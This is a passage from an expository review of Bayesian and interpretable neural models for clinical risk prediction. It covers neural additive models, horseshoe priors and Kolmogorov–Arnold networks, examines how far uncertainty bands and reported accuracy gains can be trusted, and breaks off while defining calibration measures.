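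This score can mislead, because two weights also have correlated posteriors when their measurements rise and fall together. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior correlation doesn't depend on the outcomes. A high score is therefore a reason to test a pair, but evidence for an interaction has to come from better predictions. On Bouchiat and colleagues' three small medical datasets, adding ten pairs hardly changed the log-likelihood.

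Uncertainty bands around a feature's effect curve do not require a posterior. *neuralGAM* (2025) describes software that draws them as ordinary confidence intervals. The Laplace version is attractive because a single approximation provides the bands, selects features and identifies candidate interactions.

### Results in intensive care

Bouchiat and colleagues used records from patients' first day in intensive care to predict death. The records covered 14,960 patients from MIMIC-III, a public hospital database, and 27,347 from another database, HiRID. The table gives the AUROC on held-out patients. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, can use any interaction between features and serves as an estimate of the best achievable performance.

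| Model | MIMIC-III | HiRID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain neural additive model | 0.776 | 0.896 |
| Laplace version | 0.796 | 0.901 |
| Laplace version with ten interactions | 0.802 | 0.901 |
| LightGBM | 0.806 | 0.907 |

The Bayesian version came close to LightGBM's performance while keeping its curves readable. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the posterior. The plain model in the table uses a special unit designed for jagged curves. When Bouchiat and colleagues replaced it with a standard unit, the plain model reached 0.790 on MIMIC-III, closing about 70% of the gap without Bayesian inference. However, a plain model with exactly the same architecture as the Laplace version reached only 0.775. The posterior apparently improved a smooth architecture that otherwise performed poorly.

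On the artificial data, ensembles of plain models with standard units collapsed to nearly identical curves, so the spread of the curves was a poor guide to uncertainty. Bayes by Backprop needed a lot of manual tuning and tended to underfit either the curves or their uncertainty.

Bouchiat and colleagues chart the plain model's explanation and the Bayesian one side by side for one HiRID patient. The Bayesian explanation has far fewer features, which they credit to the model's feature selection. But the charts also follow different rules, since the plain chart omits contributions below 0.1 in log-odds and the Bayesian chart omits every feature whose credible interval includes zero. Some of the apparent simplicity may come from the second rule. Bouchiat and colleagues also suggest that the intervals would help clinicians trust the model, but they did not test this with clinicians.

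### From separate bands to one patient's interval

A chart of separate effects invites the reader to combine the uncertainties by eye, which is impossible without further information. Suppose an additive model has an intercept of −0.8, which we treat as known. For one patient, glucose adds 1.1 to the log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.3, and body mass adds 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The log-odds are $-0.8 + 1.1 + 0.4 = 0.7$, so the risk is $1/(1+e^{-0.7}) = 0.67$. The variance of the sum is

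$$0.3^2 + 0.4^2 + 2\rho \times 0.3 \times 0.4,$$

where $\rho$ is the posterior correlation between the two effects.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the log-odds | 95% interval for the log-odds | 95% interval for the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.28 to 1.68 | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| −0.8 | 0.24 | 0.23 to 1.17 | 0.56 to 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | −0.60 to 2.00 | 0.35 to 0.88 |

The bands on the two effects are the same in every row. If the clinician treats patients whose risk is above one half, the correlation between the effects determines whether the whole interval falls on one side of that threshold. We would expect a negative correlation if glucose and body mass tended to rise together, like the two blood measurements in the mean-field example.

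The example also shows that omitting uncertain features from a chart can hide one that changes the prediction. The interval for body mass runs from −0.38 to 1.18, so the chart would omit body mass, even though it raises the predicted risk from 0.57 to 0.67.

Bouchiat and colleagues set the correlations between features to zero on purpose. They illustrate the reason with two unknown numbers whose sum we have measured as 20, with a noise variance of 1 and a prior variance of 100 for each number. Working out the standard deviations gives:

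| | Each number | Their sum |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers treated jointly | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| Numbers treated separately | 1.0 | 1.4 |

When two numbers are estimated jointly and an increase in one can offset a decrease in the other, each looks almost unknown. Similarly, adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves their sum unchanged. An uncertainty band that included these shifts would be very wide for a reason that doesn't matter to clinicians. Treating the curves separately avoids this problem, but each band then describes how uncertain its curve would be if all the other curves were exactly right.

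That is harmless when one curve merely shifts up by a constant and another shifts down by the same amount. But when two measurements are correlated, it is uncertain how much of the effect belongs to each, and the separate bands don't show this uncertainty. The interval for the patient's overall risk can also be too wide or too narrow, as it is under mean-field inference.

### A prior that selects inputs

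The horseshoe network of Overweg and colleagues offers something different to read, a list of the inputs that matter. It has one hidden layer, and the prior for the weight $W_{ij}$ from input $j$ to hidden unit $i$ is

$$W_{ij} \mid \tau_j, v \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, \tau_j^2 v^2), \qquad \tau_j \sim C^+(0, b_0), \qquad v \sim C^+(0, b_g),$$

where $C^+$ is the half-Cauchy distribution, which covers positive numbers and has a very long tail, and $b_0$ and $b_g$ set its width. The scale $v$ pulls all the weights towards zero, while a large $\tau_j$ lets the weights from one input escape together. The shrinkage has to be severe, because larger weights in the next layer could amplify an input whose weights were merely small.

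After training, Overweg and colleagues plotted the sizes of the weights and found two groups that differed by orders of magnitude. They set a threshold in the gap and called the inputs below it irrelevant. Retraining without those inputs did not change performance. An ordinary Gaussian prior produced no such gap.

They predicted death in two groups of patients. In MIMIC-III, they averaged each measurement over the first 48 hours, and 13.5% of the patients died. In CENTER-TBI, a study of traumatic brain injury in Europe and Israel, 25% of the patients they used died. The last three columns give the AUROC.

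| Cohort | Records | Features | Linear model, horseshoe prior | Network, Gaussian prior | Network, horseshoe prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 17,903 | 17 | 0.807 | 0.830 | 0.831 |
| CENTER-TBI | 1,613 | 38 | 0.874 | 0.869 | 0.873 |

On MIMIC-III, a network was more accurate than a linear model, but the horseshoe prior made almost no difference to accuracy. On CENTER-TBI, all three results are well within one standard error (0.013) of each other. The main reason to use the prior is therefore the list it produces.

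Much of that list makes medical sense. The network kept blood pH, which the linear model dropped, presumably because pH is dangerous when too high or too low and a straight line cannot represent this. The network dropped the total score on the Glasgow coma scale, a measure of consciousness, but kept the three component scores that add up to it.

Other omissions reflect record-keeping more than disease. The network dropped capillary refill rate, which measures how fast colour returns to the skin after pressure. The team's medical expert expected it to matter, but hospitals had recorded it for very few patients, and Overweg and colleagues filled in the missing values with the average. In the brain injury data, the network gave little weight to episodes of low blood pressure, which clinicians consider important. Overweg and colleagues suggest this is probably because staff often miss these episodes,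 so the records of many patients who had one show none. "Irrelevant" here means that a feature's recorded values did not help this network predict.

The list also gives less information about uncertainty than a Bayesian model could. Overweg and colleagues based it on average weights and a threshold, so a reader cannot see how likely a borderline feature is to belong. Because the hidden layer mixes the inputs, the list shows that pH matters but not which values are dangerous.

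### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies its input by a number. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, each connection applies a learned curve of one variable:

$$\phi(x) = w_b\, b(x) + w_s \sum_c \theta_c B_c(x)$$

The function $b$ is fixed in advance. Each $B_c$ is a smooth bump covering a short stretch of the input's range, and the coefficient $\theta_c$ sets its height. The amplitudes $w_b$ and $w_s$ scale the two parts. Each unit adds up the curves that lead into it, so a single-layer network is an additive model that uses splines instead of small networks.

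In *Interpretable Clinical Classification with Kolgomorov-Arnold Networks*, Almodóvar, Apellániz and colleagues (2025) applied the design to six health datasets. Their Logistic-KAN replaces the linear sum in logistic regression with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which may have several layers. KAAM is a simpler version with only one layer. To imitate small clinical datasets, the researchers drew 1,000 records from each of the larger datasets.

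One dataset, from a US health survey, records whether people have had heart disease or a heart attack, and about 9% had. Logistic-KAN reached an AUROC of 0.91, KAAM 0.90 and logistic regression 0.89, with 95% confidence intervals that overlap almost completely. The neural additive model scored 0.38, which is worse than random guessing, and detected none of the cases. This looks like a failed training run, so it is not evidence against neural additive models.

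The more distinctive result is that KAAM's curves are simple enough to replace with a formula, without changing the AUROC. Part of the formula for the log-odds of heart disease is:

$$-4.28 + 0.82\,\text{Stroke} + 0.52\,\text{DiffWalk} + 0.21\,\text{Smoker} + 1.15\sin(0.79\,\text{Age} + 0.6) - 1.09\sin(0.8\,\text{Age} - 2.59) + \dots$$

A past stroke multiplies the odds by $e^{0.82}$, or about 2.3. The two waves in the age terms nearly coincide and add up to roughly $2.24\sin(0.8\,\text{Age} + 0.58)$. With age in standard units, this peaks about 1.25 standard deviations above the average age and then falls. The oldest respondents may really have reported less heart disease, or the sample of 1,000 may have contained too few of them to tell. A credible band on the age curve would help a reader judge, but Almodóvar and colleagues leave estimating uncertainty to future work.

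### Distributions over the learned curves

The simplest way to get such a band is to put a distribution over the spline coefficients, as Hassan and colleagues did in 2024. Eidi, Jigjid and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Kolmogorov–Arnold networks for trustworthy Reynolds-stress closures*, do this for turbulent flow, with an independent Gaussian for each coefficient. A spline is a weighted sum of its coefficients, so at any input $x$ its height is also Gaussian:

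$$\text{mean} = \sum_c B_c(x)\,\mu_c, \qquad \text{variance} = \sum_c B_c(x)^2 \sigma_c^2$$

They also tried making the amplitudes uncertain, alone or together with the coefficients, and found that making only the coefficients uncertain gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration, size and readability. If only the amplitude $w_s$ is uncertain, the spline keeps a fixed shape that can only be scaled vertically, so its uncertainty band shrinks to zero width wherever the spline crosses zero, even where there are few data.

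Uncertain coefficients similarly fail to capture uncertainty outside the range that the bumps cover. Every $B_c(x)$ is zero there, so the spline's variance is zero too. Unless the software handles such values specially, the model could give almost no uncertainty for the contribution of a glucose level higher than any in the training data. When Eidi and colleagues tested their network on flows around unfamiliar shapes, its epistemic uncertainty rose, but by less than its errors.

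Ju (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Scientific Machine Learning*, replaces the spline coefficients with a Gaussian process for each curve. Far from the training data, the uncertainty band should widen to the prior's width, but standard approximations for large datasets can make it collapse to zero. Ju restores the missing variance. In a test with a network trained only on handwritten zeros, the average uncertainty was 5.4 times as high for sevens as for zeros. However, Ju calculates the variance of a layer's output by adding the variances of its curves as if they were independent, which the glucose example shows can be badly wrong. Neither Ju nor Eidi and colleagues used patient data.

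### What a band supports

The uncertainty band around a curve shows how closely the training data determine it, given the form of the model, the prior and the approximation. This helps identify values with little data. In the MIMIC-III model of Bouchiat and colleagues, the risk of death rises steadily with the anion gap, a measure of the balance of charged particles in the blood. Few patients have an anion gap above 20 milliequivalents per litre, and the band widens there, so a clinician has less reason to rely on the curve in that range.

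Researchers can check whether a 95% band contains the true curve 95% of the time only when they know the true curve. In *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models*, Helmersson, Pandey and colleagues (2026) checked this with simulated data on delayed health effects, such as deaths in the weeks after a cold spell. Their bands combine a Laplace approximation for the last layer with the variation across an ensemble. They simulated four kinds of true effect, 200 times each, and compared the coverage of five methods in the middle of the data, at the extremes and overall. None reached 95% coverage throughout. The neural additive model came closest in 11 of the 12 comparisons of the cumulative effect. Including the ensemble's variation improved its coverage in every simulation.

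The neural curves need particular caution at the extremes, because they tended to flatten where data were scarce, which understates a real effect. When Helmersson and colleagues applied the five methods to 4,638 days of temperature and mortality data from Chicago, the neural model had the narrowest intervals in the sparse cold range. The true curve for Chicago is unknown, but narrow intervals in that range are only weak evidence that the data determine the curve well.

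These bands are also pointwise, meaning that each band is meant to contain the true value with 95% probability at any single temperature. The probability that it contains the whole curve is lower. Software can widen the band to cover the whole curve by finding the largest deviation anywhere along the curve for each posterior sample. In an example from *Tutorial on Bayesian Functional Regression Using Stan* (2025), this made the band about 32% wider. The difference matters for claims that a curve has a dip, because a dip is a feature of the whole shape.

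A feature can be important even if its curve has a narrow band around zero, because other features in the model may carry the same information. In the MIMIC-III model, the curve for bicarbonate was completely flat, although low bicarbonate is a sign of metabolic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid. Bicarbonate added nothing to the model because the anion gap, which is calculated partly from bicarbonate, was already included. When Bouchiat and colleagues retrained the model without the anion gap, the curve showed a higher risk at low levels of bicarbonate.

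A credible interval also doesn't show that an association is causal. The heart formula gives difficulty walking a coefficient of 0.52, which multiplies the odds of heart disease by about 1.7. Heart disease can itself make walking difficult, which probably explains some of that association. A larger survey would narrow the interval around 0.52 without changing this. Almodóvar and colleagues propose that clinicians change a patient's values on screen to ask, for example, what would happen if the patient stopped smoking. But the formula compares smokers with non-smokers who otherwise have the same recorded answers, so it can't predict the effect of quitting, even with a credible interval.

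A band can also be narrow around a curve of the wrong form. Zhou, Xiong and Singh (2018) proposed an early Bayesian additive network in *Building Bayesian Neural Networks with Blocks*, and they warn that missing an interaction leads to wrong conclusions about a feature's influence. Suppose two independent blood markers are each high in half of patients. The log-odds of disease are 1 when both markers are high or both are low, and −1 when they differ. Changing either marker alone then moves every patient's risk from 0.27 to 0.73 or back.

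Averaged over all patients, though, the risk is 0.5 whether a marker is high or low, so the best additive model gives neither marker an effect. With 10,000 patients, the 95% band for each effect would run from about −0.04 to 0.04. More data would narrow the band further even though no additive model is right, because the posterior contains only additive models.

### When layers are stacked

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network with a second layer can represent this kind of interaction, because it applies new curves to sums of the first layer's outputs. The theorem behind the design states that any continuous function of $M$ variables on a bounded range has the form

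$$f(x) = \sum_{q=1}^{2M+1} \Phi_q\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{M} \phi_{q,k}(x_k)\Big).$$

For the 22 features in the heart disease table, that would mean 990 inner curves and 45 outer ones. Practical networks may need fewer, but the number of curves is the smaller problem.

Suppose a small network computes the log-odds by adding a glucose curve and a body-mass curve and squaring the sum. If the body-mass curve contributes $b$ and the glucose curve rises from 0 to 1, the log-odds change by $(1+b)^2 - b^2 = 1 + 2b$. They rise by 1 for a patient with $b = 0$ but fall by 1 for a patient with $b = -1$. Even a reader who knows the glucose curve exactly can't tell from it alone whether high glucose raises the risk.

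Adding a posterior makes the inner curves even harder to interpret. Turning both upside down and reflecting the outer curve to match leaves every prediction unchanged. If the prior is symmetric, a rising glucose curve and its mirror image are therefore equally probable, and their average is flat. An approximation that covers only one peak of the posterior would show one of the two curves, perhaps with a narrow band, and which one would depend on the random initialization. The network still has a meaningful posterior predictive distribution for each patient, but the band on an inner curve no longer shows the uncertainty in the feature's effect.

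Almodóvar and colleagues acknowledge that Logistic-KAN is difficult to interpret when it has several layers, and they built their charts for the one-layer version, KAAM. In their results, KAAM lost little accuracy. Logistic-KAN classified 98% of people correctly into seven categories of body weight, and KAAM 95%. On hospital admissions for diabetes, KAAM did better, with 55% against 51%.

Where interactions matter, joint networks for a few chosen pairs of features are easier to read than a second layer, because software can plot each pair's effect as a surface, along with its uncertainty. One pair that Bouchiat and colleagues found in MIMIC-III linked many white blood cells and few platelets to a higher risk of death, which fits a known disorder. Another combined slow blood clotting with low oxygen. They found no earlier research on this combination, so they call for follow-up studies.

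## What reported accuracy gains show

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network with a distribution over its curves could give clinicians readable effects, each with an uncertainty band. In *Bayesian Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks (Bayesian-KANs)*, Hassan (2024) proposed such a network for diagnosis and tested it on two small public benchmark datasets. The diabetes dataset covers 768 Pima Indian women, with eight measurements each. The heart disease dataset covers 303 patients, with 13 measurements each. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988), a patient counts as having the disease if an angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels, shows a major vessel narrowed by more than half.

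The F1 score combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC | "Uncertainty interval" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Logistic regression | 76.5% | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Diabetes | Random forest | 78.4% | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.81 |
| Diabetes | Ordinary neural network | 77.2% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
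| Diabetes | Bayesian network | 80.1% | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| Heart | Logistic regression | 82.5% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| Heart | Support vector machine | 84.1% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.87 |
| Heart | Ordinary neural network | 83.4% | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| Heart | Bayesian network | 85.7% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.88 |

The Bayesian network performs best on every measure. Hassan concludes that it is also easier to interpret, and that its uncertainty estimates guarantee doctors "more solid and trustworthy decision support".

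### A lead of three patients, or one

Hassan does not state how many patients were in the test set. Researchers commonly hold out 20%, which would be 154 patients in the diabetes data and 61 in the heart disease data. The network would then have classified about three more patients correctly than the next most accurate model on the diabetes data, and about one more on the heart disease data.

The usual 95% margin for an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ patients is

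$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

The 95% margin of error is plus or minus 6.3 percentage points for an accuracy of 80.1% on 154 patients, and 8.8 points for 85.7% on 61 patients. The leads in accuracy are smaller, at 1.7 and 1.6 points respectively.

A single 20% split can't produce the reported accuracies, though. No whole number of correct predictions out of 154 gives 80.1%, since 123 gives 79.9% and 124 gives 80.5%. No whole number out of 61 gives 85.7% either. Hassan may have used a different test size or averaged over several splits, but mentions neither.

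These margins also treat each model separately. When two models face the same patients, both tend to get the easy ones right, so the difference between them is less noisy than the margins suggest. What matters is the patients on whom exactly one model is right. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, use this to calculate the probability that a winning model is really no better than the runner-up. If $x_1$ patients are right only under the winner and $x_2$ only under the runner-up, their formula reduces to

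$$P(\text{no better}) = P\big(B \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big), \qquad B \sim \mathrm{Beta}(x_1 + 1,\; x_2 + 1).$$

Papers rarely report $x_1$ and $x_2$. Christodoulou and colleagues therefore estimated how often two models are both right, using five network designs on 12 medical imaging tasks, and found a median of 67%. Applying the formula to Hassan's leads gives:

| Patients tested | Both models right | Diabetes | Heart disease |
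|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 20% | as often as possible | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| All, by cross-validation | 67% | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| All, by cross-validation | as often as possible | below 0.001 | 0.02 |

Only the last row would be convincing, but it assumes that the Bayesian network is right about every patient the other model is right about, which is very unlikely for two such different models. With the 67% overlap, a test of a 1.7-point lead would require about 2,300 patients for the probability to fall below 5%, three times as many as the diabetes dataset contains. The 67% comes from images and may be too low for tables of patient records, so the true probabilities could lie anywhere between the rows.

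Hassan's paper is not unusual in this. In the papers Christodoulou and colleagues examined from a leading medical imaging conference in 2023, the median lead was one percentage point and the median classification test set had 500 images. Among the 43 classification papers with enough information to estimate the probability of a false claim, that probability was above 5% in 86% of papers and above 30% in 58%. Only 13% of classification papers reported any significance test.

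Such a gain can mean little. When Almodóvar and colleagues rounded the coefficients in their heart disease formula, its accuracy rose from 0.83 to 0.86, a larger gain than either of Hassan's leads. They say the increase is not statistically significant, and suggest that rounding may have slightly reduced overfitting.

Accuracy is a poor measure when a disease is rare. A neural additive model that detected none of the heart disease cases had an accuracy of 0.90, because about 90% of the people in the data didn't have the disease. Logistic-KAN found 95% of the cases but had an accuracy of 0.84.

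### An interval around the test score

Each interval in the "uncertainty interval" column surrounds a model's accuracy, and calculating one doesn't require a Bayesian model. Every model has one, including the random forest, which has no weights to put a posterior over. Hassan presents the tight intervals on the heart data as a sign that the Bayesian framework handles uncertainty well, but all four models in that table have intervals five points wide.

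The intervals are too narrow even as confidence intervals for accuracy. If Hassan had tested all 768 women, the binomial interval around 80.1% would run from 77.3% to 82.9%, which is wider than the printed 78% to 82%. An interval as narrow as the printed one would need about 1,500 test patients. On the heart data, testing all 303 patients would give an interval from 81.8% to 89.6%, compared with the printed 83% to 88%. The printed intervals may show how much accuracy varied between training runs, but repeating the training does not add patients to the test.

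Hassan plots intervals for the network's predictions in a separate figure and reports that the predictions were less certain for patients with borderline glucose levels. Any model that relies heavily on glucose would give this result, because a borderline level puts the predicted risk near one half, where the outcome is hardest to predict. Logistic regression would show the same uncertainty without a posterior. To show that the posterior adds information, Hassan would need to separate the epistemic part of the uncertainty from the rest and check whether it helps identify wrong predictions. Hassan defines both parts but reports no values for either, and no calibration results.

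### Equations without curves

The claim of interpretability depends on the network's structure, and it is hard to tell what that structure was. Hassan describes splines whose parameters have probability distributions. The printed formula for the first layer is

$$z_i = \Psi_i(x_i) = \mu_i + \sigma_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

where $x_i$ is the patient's value for feature $i$. That value does not appear on the right-hand side. Taken literally, a very low glucose level and a very high one would produce the same distribution for $z_i$, so the network could not use glucose at all.

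The network evidently did learn, so the formula probably leaves something out. If $\mu_i$ stands for a spline evaluated at $x_i$, the first layer contains a curve for each feature. If it stands for $x_i$ itself, the layer only adds random noise to the patient's measurements and contains no curves to interpret.

The formula for the hidden layers is

$$h_j = \Phi_j\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, z_i + b_j\Big).$$

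The weights $w_{ij}$ and the constant $b_j$ have Gaussian distributions. Hassan used three hidden layers and set $\Phi_j$ to ReLU, a fixed function that replaces negative numbers with zero. These layers form an ordinary Bayesian neural network. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network would have learned curves instead of weights.

Hassan's printed formula for the final prediction also averages over the prior, $P(\Theta)$, when it should average over the posterior. With the prior, the training data would have no effect on the prediction. This looks like a slip, because Hassan defines the posterior correctly a few pages earlier.

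The software may well have done something more sensible than the equations describe. But even if it implemented a true Kolmogorov–Arnold network, three hidden layers would make its individual curves very hard to interpret, for the same reason that the glucose curve in a squared sum cannot show whether glucose raises the risk. Hassan's results include no plot of how the predicted risk changes with glucose or any other feature.

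The tables do not show how much the posterior contributed to accuracy. Hassan says in the introduction that the network outperforms conventional Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, but neither table includes one. The nearest comparison is with an ordinary neural network, whose size and settings Hassan does not give. Hassan attributes the better accuracy to prior information and less overfitting, but a different architecture or more careful tuning could equally explain it. The comparison models also differ, with a random forest only in the diabetes table and a support vector machine only in the heart table.

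Most of an accuracy gain can disappear when a Bayesian network is compared with a better-designed non-Bayesian one, as in Bouchiat and colleagues' intensive care results. Comparing the Bayesian network with a non-Bayesian one of the same architecture helps to estimate the posterior's effect on accuracy for that architecture. A comparison with the best non-Bayesian network shows how much accuracy a hospital would gain over a good alternative.

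### What a plausible ranking proves

Hassan's remaining evidence for interpretability is a ranking of features by influence. Glucose and body mass index ranked highest on the diabetes data, while cholesterol, age and resting blood pressure ranked highest on the heart data. Hassan does not explain how the network produced these rankings, but argues that they support the model's interpretability because they agree with medical knowledge.

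We would expect almost any competent model to produce the diabetes ranking, since doctors diagnose diabetes by measuring glucose. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis* cites an earlier study in which glucose, body mass index and age dominated the predictions of gradient boosting, a method based on decision trees. A model therefore doesn't need a posterior to identify these features. The same paper cites a comparison in which explanation methods disagreed on the ranking of features for diabetes, so it matters which method Hassan used.

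The heart ranking in *Explainable Transfer Learning with Residual Attention BiLSTM* is more surprising. It puts chest pain type first and age fifth, and neither cholesterol nor resting blood pressure is in the top five. *Dynamic F1-score-based voting strategies for multi-class classification* also uses the 303 patients, and its leading features are maximum heart rate, chest pain type and the number of major vessels visible on a type of X-ray. Simmons (2021) found that maximum heart rate and ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical signal during exercise, were two of the three statistically significant features in the Cleveland data.

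This does not prove that Hassan's ranking is wrong. Two models can predict about equally well from different measurements, and faithful explanations of them would then rank the measurements differently. Cholesterol might also matter less here than a doctor would expect, because everyone in the dataset had an angiogram, so their doctors presumably already suspected heart disease. High cholesterol raises the risk of narrowed vessels over many years, but among people already under investigation, chest pain and the response to exercise may be better clues to whose vessels are narrow now.

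*Explainable Transfer Learning with Residual Attention BiLSTM* describes its ranking as consistent with European and American cardiology guidelines. Two quite different rankings can therefore both agree with medical knowledge. Such agreement is easy to achieve because the features are measurements that doctors already take from heart patients. There are 286 ways to choose three of the 13 features, and a cardiologist could give a sensible medical reason for most of them.

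Agreement with medical knowledge can offer some reassurance that a model has not picked up something absurd, such as a patient's record number. It cannot show that the ranking faithfully describes the model. A more direct check would be to shuffle the cholesterol values among the test patients and measure how much the accuracy falls. If it hardly changes, the model did not depend much on cholesterol, however important cholesterol is in medicine. (When two features carry similar information, shuffling them together as well as separately avoids underrating both.)

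The rankings also lack uncertainty estimates, which a Bayesian model could provide. Each network sampled from the posterior has its own ranking, so Hassan could have reported how often cholesterol came first. With 303 patients, the order might vary considerably between plausible networks.

No clinician took part in Hassan's study, so it did not measure clinicians' trust. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports explaining an AI system's classification of heartbeats, and 11 agreed that the reports increased their trust. The paper describes this as formative feedback, not clinical validation. The survey recorded the cardiologists' ratings after they read the explanations, but it does not show whether they would have spotted the system's mistakes.

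### The same claims in newer papers

More recent papers often combine the same claims, and some report measures that Hassan did not, such as calibration. *BUCAN* (Sagar, 2026) adds a Bayesian classifier to a network for medical images and reports better accuracy, calibration and interpretability than existing models on four datasets, including images of eye disease and skin cancer.

For interpretability, Sagar uses Grad-CAM to make heat maps of the parts of an image that most affected the output, and says that the maps highlight clinically relevant regions. Researchers routinely make such maps for ordinary image networks, so they are not a benefit of the posterior. A map can also highlight the right region when the diagnosis is wrong. If a network mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, its map would probably still highlight the mole.

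*MedBayes-Lite* (2025) applies Bayesian methods to medical question answering and clinical prediction. It reports a 32 to 48% reduction in overconfidence, and says that flagging uncertain predictions for human review could prevent up to 41% of diagnostic errors in simulated clinical settings. Both figures concern uncertainty, so they are more relevant than accuracy to the purpose of a posterior. The paper also concludes that the results demonstrate better interpretability, but neither figure concerns the reasons for a prediction.

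*The Effectiveness of Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks in the Healthcare Domain* (2025) does not compute a posterior, but it does test its accuracy gains for statistical significance. On heart disease data, a Kolmogorov–Arnold network reached 86.8% accuracy and an ordinary network 78.0%. A McNemar test compared the 26 patients that only the Kolmogorov–Arnold network got right with the 6 that only the ordinary network did. The p-value was 0.0005, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

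The gap may come from duplicate records in the data. The paper describes 303 heart patients but later divides 1,025 into training and test sets. One circulating 1,025-row version of the heart data contains hundreds of duplicates, and Simmons found duplicates and coding errors in several popular heart datasets. If the 1,025 rows are copies of the original 303, each patient appears more than three times on average, and a random split would put a copy of nearly every test patient in the training set. This would favour models that memorise better, and the paper's Kolmogorov–Arnold networks had 3.8 to 7.7 times as many parameters as the models they were compared with.

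The same problem is clearer in the liver disease results. To balance the classes, the researchers drew 416 records with replacement from the 167 patients without liver disease before separating the test set, so copies of the same patient could be in both the training and test sets. A significance test cannot correct for this possible overlap, because it assumes that the test patients are new to both models. The reported AUROC is also inconsistent, at 0.89 in the text and 0.73 in the plotted curve.

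The paper's evidence for interpretability is a formula extracted from the trained heart network. Readers can inspect the formula, but it is long, with cubes and hyperbolic tangents nested inside other functions. It uses seven of the ten measurements available to the network and leaves out cholesterol and resting blood pressure, two of Hassan's three leading features.

| Paper | Main quantities reported | Basis for the claim of interpretability |
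|---|---|---|
| Hassan | Accuracy, F1, AUROC | Structure of the network, ranking of features |
| Sagar | Accuracy, calibration | Heat maps |
| *MedBayes-Lite* | Overconfidence, simulated error prevention | Better uncertainty estimates |
| *The Effectiveness of Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks in the Healthcare Domain* | Accuracy, F1, AUROC, paired tests | Extracted formula |

### A fair comparison

A fair test of the posterior would keep the architecture, input features and tuning effort the same, and change only how the network handles its weights. Because averaging alone can improve accuracy, a single ordinary network is not enough of a baseline. Four versions would separate the possible reasons for a gain:

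| Version | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | The starting point |
| Average of several ordinary networks with different random starts | The benefit of averaging |
| Bayesian network using only the average value of each weight | The benefit of Bayesian training, such as less overfitting |
| Bayesian network averaging over sampled weights | The benefit of the full posterior predictive distribution |

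If the full Bayesian network beats a single ordinary network but only matches a plain ensemble, a hospital could get the same accuracy from the ensemble. If it only matches a network trained with the same prior but a single set of weights, the prior may have improved training, but the spread of the weights added nothing to accuracy, though it might still be useful as a warning. The comparison should also include logistic regression and a tree-based method, because a complicated network that cannot beat them offers little benefit in accuracy.

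With only a few hundred patients, accuracy measured on one random split depends too much on luck. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into ten groups and test each group on a model trained on the other nine, so every patient is in the test group once. Repeating this with new random groups reduces the influence of any one division. All versions of the model being compared must use the same groups, and researchers should remove duplicates before forming them. Each time, they should use only the nine training groups to choose features, fill in missing values, balance classes and tune settings.

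Repetition can create false precision, however. Ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation produce 100 differences in accuracy, but they all come from the same patients. If the differences have standard deviation $s$, treating them as independent gives a standard error of $s/\sqrt{100}$, or $0.1s$. A common correction for the overlap between training sets gives

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}} = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{9}} \approx 0.35s,$$

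which makes the interval three and a half times as wide.

Within each round, researchers should also publish how many patients only one version classified correctly, so readers can run a paired test. Accuracy ignores useful information, because predicted risks of 0.51 and 0.99 count as the same answer. Log-likelihood uses the predicted risks themselves, so it can reveal an improvement even when every classification stays the same.

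The 303 heart patients all come from the Cleveland data, so even perfect cross-validation would only show how the versions compare on patients from one source. The UCI Machine Learning Repository also holds heart disease data from Hungary, Switzerland and a veterans' hospital in Long Beach, although, according to its description, machine-learning researchers had used only the Cleveland data. Training all four versions on the Cleveland data and testing them on the other three datasets would be a harder test of whether a Bayesian network is still more accurate. The files have missing values, which every version would need to handle in the same way.

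## Testing whether the uncertainty finds the model's errors

A Bayesian network that is no more accurate than an ordinary one can still be useful if its predictions spread out more for the patients it gets wrong. Researchers usually report three measures of how good the probabilities are, but only one depends on this spread.

### Three measures on ten patients

Suppose a network gives five patients a 0.2 risk of death, and one of them dies. It gives five others a 0.8 risk, and three of them die.

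The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Seven of the ten patients had the outcome that the network considered more likely, and each contributes $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The other three contribute $0.8^2 = 0.64$ each, so the score is 0.22. Perfect predictions score 0, and giving everyone a risk of one half scores 0.25.

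Expected calibration error sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean predicted risk $\bar p_b$ and the observed frequency $\bar y_b$ in each bin, weighted by the number of patients $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\big|$$

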